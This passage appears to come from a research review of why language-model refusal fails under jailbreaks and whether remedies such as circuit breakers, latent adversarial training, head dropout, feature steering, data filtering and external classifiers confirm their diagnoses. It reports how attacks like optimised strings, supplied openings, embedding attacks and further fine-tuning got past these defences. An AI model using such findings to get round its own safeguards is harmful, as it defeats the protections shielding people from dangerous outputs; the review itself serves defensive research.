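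Probabilities should therefore be calibrated, meaning that among attempts given a 20% chance, about 20% succeed. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - y_n)^2,$$

where $p_n$ is the predicted probability and $y_n$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. If the probe in the example gives flagged attempts an 80% chance and the others 20%, as would be right in a balanced dataset, it scores 0.16. Giving every attempt a 4% chance scores 0.038. Correcting the probe's probabilities to about 14% and 1% brings its score down to 0.035, so most of its apparent skill disappears.

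Each prompt also needs several sampled replies. Kumar and Ahuja labelled each jailbreak from a single reply, generated by always taking the most probable next token. A prompt that works on 30% of tries would then count as either a success or a failure. Angell and colleagues used ten replies, which can distinguish a 30% chance of success from a 90% one but not a 1% chance from zero. Errors by the judge would most distort the estimates for prompts that rarely work.

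The last requirement is to test the method on models that were not used to develop it. Angell et al. measured similarity four fifths of the way through the network because that depth predicted transfer best, apparently on the same models they reported, so another depth may work better for a new model family. He et al. found the same important attention heads in Llama and Vicuna, but Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama, so this is weak evidence that the heads would be useful in an unrelated model. A forecast for a commercial product would also have to account for the classifiers around the model.

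Researchers could test explanations of single jailbreaks in a similar way. If the "Developer Mode" prompt worked partly because it resembled a programming task, removing the parts that activate the code feature should make it fail more often, while removing the same amount of other text should have less effect. They could record that prediction before editing the prompt, then count refusals over repeated replies.

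## What happens when training is changed to fit the diagnosis

An explanation of why refusal fails should also predict which change to a model would make refusal fail less often. If the explanation is right, fixing the supposed cause should protect the model even against attacks it wasn't trained on. Better resistance to familiar attacks is much weaker evidence, because ordinary training on those attacks would produce it too.

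A remedy can also work for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. Adding safety examples or making the model more cautious in general may reduce jailbreaks on its own, so the best tests repeat the training on the same data without the change being tested. HARC passed such a test, since training on the harmfulness and refusal directions helped beyond the rest of its training method. Recovery training had a more mixed result, protecting much better against supplied openings than against optimised strings.

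### Disrupting the states that produce harmful answers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal training leaves harmful internal states intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Circuit breakers make those states useless. The model has to compute a harmful answer to write it, whatever the prompt, so the protection shouldn't depend on the attack.

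They trained on harmful answers with the requests removed, since a visible request might have made the model refuse before it entered a harmful state. For each activation $h$ on this text, the penalty was

$$\max\left(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{original}}, h_{\text{new}})\right).$$

If the original activation is $(3, 4)$, the penalty is 1 for leaving it there and 0 for moving it to the perpendicular $(4, -3)$. A second penalty kept activations on ordinary conversations close to their original values. The training does not specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer, so the model may start producing nonsense.

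The results are dated, but they are still a clear test of the idea. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The middle Mistral column is for an earlier version that its developers had trained against optimised strings.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, trained on strings | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
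| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Optimised strings | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewriting by another model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Supplied opening | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Training Mistral on strings protected it against strings but hardly at all against rewriting. Circuit breakers helped against every attack, as the diagnosis predicts, but their protection still depended on which harms the training covered. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category at a time, protection was strongest for that category and weaker for less similar ones.

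General ability barely changed, but over-refusal on real user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. The tests covered only single-turn conversations.

Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping the reply whenever a probe detected a harmful state. At about the same rate of over-refusal, a small neural-network probe cut the average attack success rate on Llama from 32.6% to 6.8% across five tests, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. Harmful answers evidently involve recognisable internal states, but detecting them provides much of the benefit even without disrupting them. The attacks didn't target the probe, so these results may overstate how well it works.

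Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reached a 100% success rate by improving an attack on the vectors that represent the input tokens. Zou and colleagues had measured 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral for this kind of attack. Schwinn's result shows that the harmful answers were still reachable, but prompts may not succeed as often because someone who can only send text can't set those vectors freely.

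In a more recent comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) found that circuit breakers reduced fluency almost to zero on three of four models. They rated fluency on replies to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are meant to cause something close to a breakdown, so the scores are little evidence of how the models would write for ordinary users.

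### Refusing while under internal attack

Latent adversarial training starts from the diagnosis that fine-tuning suppresses unwanted abilities without removing them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried to find those abilities and train against them directly. For each harmful request $x$, an algorithm searches for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes a harmful reply more likely. Training then raises the probability of refusing with that change in place. In simplified form, the model learns to minimise

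$$-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x, \delta^*), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta(\text{harmful reply} \mid x, \delta).$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the disturbance small. Changing activations takes far less computation than searching for text that has the same effect. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, compared with plain refusal training, their method needed 9 times the computation and training against optimised strings needed over 6,500 times.

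They compared the method with refusal training alone, which is the control that many such studies lack. These are their success rates on Llama 3 8B, again from 2024:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplied opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised strings | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus an optimised string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

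Refusal training accounted for most of the improvement except against rewriting, where it made the model slightly more vulnerable. Adding internal attacks then improved the results in every row. The last column also includes attacks on the input vectors, so for Llama 3 we can't tell how much of the gain came from disturbing the deeper layers. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that in some cases most of the successful attacks their judge counted may have been false positives. They also found working jailbreaks by hand.

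Assogba and colleagues later compared latent adversarial training with their own run-time method. Latent adversarial training reached a higher peak safety score on three of four models. On the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, it matched their method's safety but reduced the model's usefulness more.

None of this shows that the training removed the harmful abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking to suppress biological knowledge, with and without latent adversarial training. Both protections quickly failed when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. That text didn't teach the suppressed biology, so the models must have kept that knowledge. The diagnosis therefore seems correct, but it also applies to the training designed in response to it.

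Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, think that earlier versions fell short because their internal attacks were too similar. Most pushed the model towards a fixed harmful reply, whereas real jailbreaks lead to stories, code and hypothetical scenarios as well as direct answers. Chen and colleagues instead learn several disturbances at once in an early layer, with no target reply. They measure the average shift each disturbance causes in a deeper layer, make these shifts the columns of a matrix $C$, and maximise its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

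This rewards shifts that are large and different from each other. For example, two identical shifts of $(3, 0)$ give a nuclear norm of about 4.2, while shifts of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ give 6. The model then learns to refuse under all the disturbances, and a further penalty keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original.

On three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report more varied harmful replies during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards, without excessive refusals. This fits the coverage account. However, they measured variety by grouping replies with similar meanings, and two replies can differ in meaning even when refusal failed in the same way. Measuring overlap with the activations that real attacks produce would be more direct.

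### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

If refusal is fragile because it depends on a few attention heads, spreading it over more of them should make it harder to bypass. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction. In one example, Llama 3 8B gave detailed harmful instructions after they switched off 50 of its 1,024 heads. Several kinds of jailbreak also lowered the combined score of Llama 2's eight highest-scoring heads. But the score ignores sign, so a head that pushes against refusal can score as high as one that supports it.

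Their remedy is a form of dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. They fine-tuned each model on its own replies to 256 harmful instructions. Each head had a 50% chance of being off at each step, so the model couldn't rely on any particular head to refuse. They doubled the output of the remaining heads to keep the expected total the same. All the heads stayed on for harmless instructions.

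Most of the harmful instructions came from a 2022 collection, which predates the attacks in the tests. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies before and after training, and the over-refusal rate on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Evolved prompts | Optimised strings | Adaptive search | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 79.1 → 81.1 |
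| Llama 3 8B | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 62.6 → 60.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 54.3 → 54.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 | 14.5 → 13.3 |

These gains are very large, yet over-refusal barely increased and scores on general tests changed little. A general increase in caution is therefore unlikely to explain them.

The results don't establish that spreading refusal over more heads caused the gains. Huang and colleagues mainly compare their trained models with the original models, but the informative comparison would be with models given the same fine-tuning without dropout. They did show that the trained models keep refusing when more heads are turned off, but the models were trained under nearly the same condition. Dropout may also have made the models less sensitive to disturbances of any kind, which would help against jailbreaks wherever refusal was located.

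### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Refusal training usually shows a model which requests to refuse without stating the rule. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains reasoning models to recall its written safety policy and apply it before answering. Yuan and colleagues describe supervised training that does this. If jailbreaks succeed because models never work out what a rule implies for an unusual request, deliberative alignment should help most when harmful requests are disguised in unfamiliar ways.

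The 2026 comparison by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem is a fair test of the general idea, though not of OpenAI's own models. Training on replies that reason about harm helped much less on WildJailbreak, where many prompts disguise the request, than on StrongREJECT. The diagnosis predicts the opposite, that reasoning should help most with disguised requests.

It reduced over-refusal in all three models and almost eliminated it in Gemma 2 9B. Working through a rule seems to help models recognise when an alarming word is harmless.

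Reasoning can also go wrong after the model has noticed the danger, as it did when o1 answered some past-tense requests. Trick-question training seemed to help mainly at this later step. Writing out a chain of thought gives a model another chance to refuse, but a misleading prompt can also affect that reasoning. Larger models with more reinforcement learning may well handle this better than the small ones in these experiments.

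### Restoring features while the model runs

The evidence that jailbreaks suppress safety features suggests a remedy that needs no retraining. Assogba and colleagues looked for sparse-autoencoder features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, then pushed those features back while the model ran.

They compared the same words of the request with and without the jailbreak around them, so that the text of the jailbreak itself wouldn't dominate the result. A statistical test kept features that shifted consistently across 2,020 pairs, and they ranked these by the size of the typical shift relative to its variation. If $z$ is the list of feature activations, the correction is

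$$z' = z + \alpha\,(m \odot \Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the plain and jailbroken versions, $m$ selects the chosen features, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

In the earlier example, the danger feature had an activation of 3.75 on the plain request and 1.25 on the jailbreak. If that difference is typical, adding 2.5 restores the feature exactly. But the correction is the same for every prompt, so it would also raise the feature from 3 to 5.5 on a jailbreak that lowered it less, and from 0 to 2.5 on a harmless request. Assogba and colleagues point out that the correction reduces to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, so the features are used only to choose that vector.

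The correction was learned from five attacks that wrap a request in a template, then tested on a different template, six attacks that rewrite the request, and an automated method that adapts its prompts to the model's replies. On all four models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters, it balanced safety and usefulness better than the same kind of steering without an autoencoder. The difference was largest on Llama 3.1 8B.

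This transfer is good evidence that different jailbreaks change some of the same features. Strong protection often took tens to hundreds of features, which agrees with Swain and Dutta's finding that restoring a single feature rarely brings back refusal. The choice of features also matters. On Llama 3.1, the balance became worse when Assogba and colleagues compared whole prompts instead of matching words, or skipped the statistical test.

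The main drawback was that instruction-following got worse. As safety rose, scores on an instruction-following test fell roughly in proportion, while general knowledge was much less affected. The theory of competing objectives would lead us to expect this if many jailbreaks work by using a model's willingness to follow instructions. It also makes the safety score harder to interpret. The judges gave lower harm scores to less useful answers, so a model that had become worse at following instructions would look safer even if training had not restored its signal to refuse.

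### Removing the knowledge instead of inhibiting it

All of these remedies leave the harmful knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep it out by filtering the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. Another version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

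The filtered models did much worse on questions about this biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. When they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Further training on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, didn't bring the knowledge back. The filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about this biology, over ten times more than the other safeguards withstood.

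This is the clearest evidence for the distinction between inhibition and inability, because unrelated training can't restore facts a model never learned. The protection still has a limit, since 10,000 steps is not much training. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, because the biology dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to build.

Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about a research abstract placed in the prompt, and they could do the same if a search tool retrieved the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when someone both trained the model further and supplied the text.

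Filtering training data also works poorly for general tendencies. Models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise scientific facts because these come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no specialised knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. Some exposure to bad behaviour may even help a model recognise it.

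Abilities with both good and bad uses are the hardest case. Filtering can separate harmful from harmless knowledge only if they mostly appear in different documents. In the dispute over "fix this code", they don't, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. Removing that skill would also stop the model from helping defenders. O'Brien and colleagues use an existing benchmark, so they don't have to decide where to draw the line. They suggest that a company could leave dual-use facts out of a closed model and let trusted users look them up in a database. That might work for facts, but a database can't easily supply a general skill such as programming.

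### Accepting that refusal will sometimes fail

External classifiers are meant to stop an answer from reaching the user when a jailbreak gets past the model's refusal, so they don't require a correct diagnosis of refusal. Cunningham and colleagues trained Anthropic's classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a constitution, a written description of what to allow and what to block. This one covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

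In the production version, which they tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe reads the model's own activations as it writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the final score is

$$0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}},$$

where each $z$ is a logit. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

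Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score a reply before it is finished. A harmful reply may begin harmlessly, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag that beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's logits over 16 tokens and weighted the training loss at each position in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the average at token $t$. If three positions have averages of $-2$, $-2$ and $3$, the last gets nearly 99% of the weight.

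Paid attackers tried to get successive versions to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to at least six, each with a detail score at least half that of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
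| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

No attack on the production version obtained answers to all eight questions at that level in about 1,700 hours of testing. The saving in computation is also certain, but the ranking by robustness is much less so because the counts are so small. If the production version were only as robust as the two classifiers in sequence, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and would see one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, we would see one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

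The paid testers didn't find every weakness either. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, although this took great effort and automated tools.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues' reconstruction of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop can't come from the new design. The low rate may also depend on the narrow subject, since Claude Fable 5's classifiers, which also cover cybersecurity, block many requests that are probably harmless as a precaution.

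The probe, like Latent Guard, shows that activations can contain a usable signal of harm even when the model goes on to answer. However, the probe reads the reply as well as the prompt, so it may often detect harm only after the model has begun writing harmful content. Detection at that point is soon enough to block the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model failed to refuse at the start.

### How far each remedy supports its diagnosis

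| Remedy | Diagnosis tested | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Harmful states remain reachable after refusal training | Yes: protection carried over to unfamiliar attacks, and later attacks and training could still recover the answers |
| Latent adversarial training | Fine-tuning suppresses abilities without removing them | Yes, but mainly because further training undid the remedy too |
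| More varied internal attacks | Earlier training covered too few ways of failing | Partly: variety and robustness rose together, but overlap with real attacks is the missing measure |
| Spreading refusal over attention heads | Refusal depends on too few heads | Mostly shows that the remedy helps, since the main comparison doesn't isolate dropout |
| Reasoning about rules | Models don't work out how a rule applies to an unusual request | Weakly: it helped least on a test with many disguised requests |
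| Restoring features at run time | Different jailbreaks change some of the same features | Partly: the correction transferred, but it also weakened instruction-following |
| Filtering pretraining data | Refusal inhibits knowledge that the model still has | Yes, for specialised facts; not for general tendencies or dual-use skills |
| External classifiers | None: they assume that refusal will sometimes fail | Shows only that the remedy helps |
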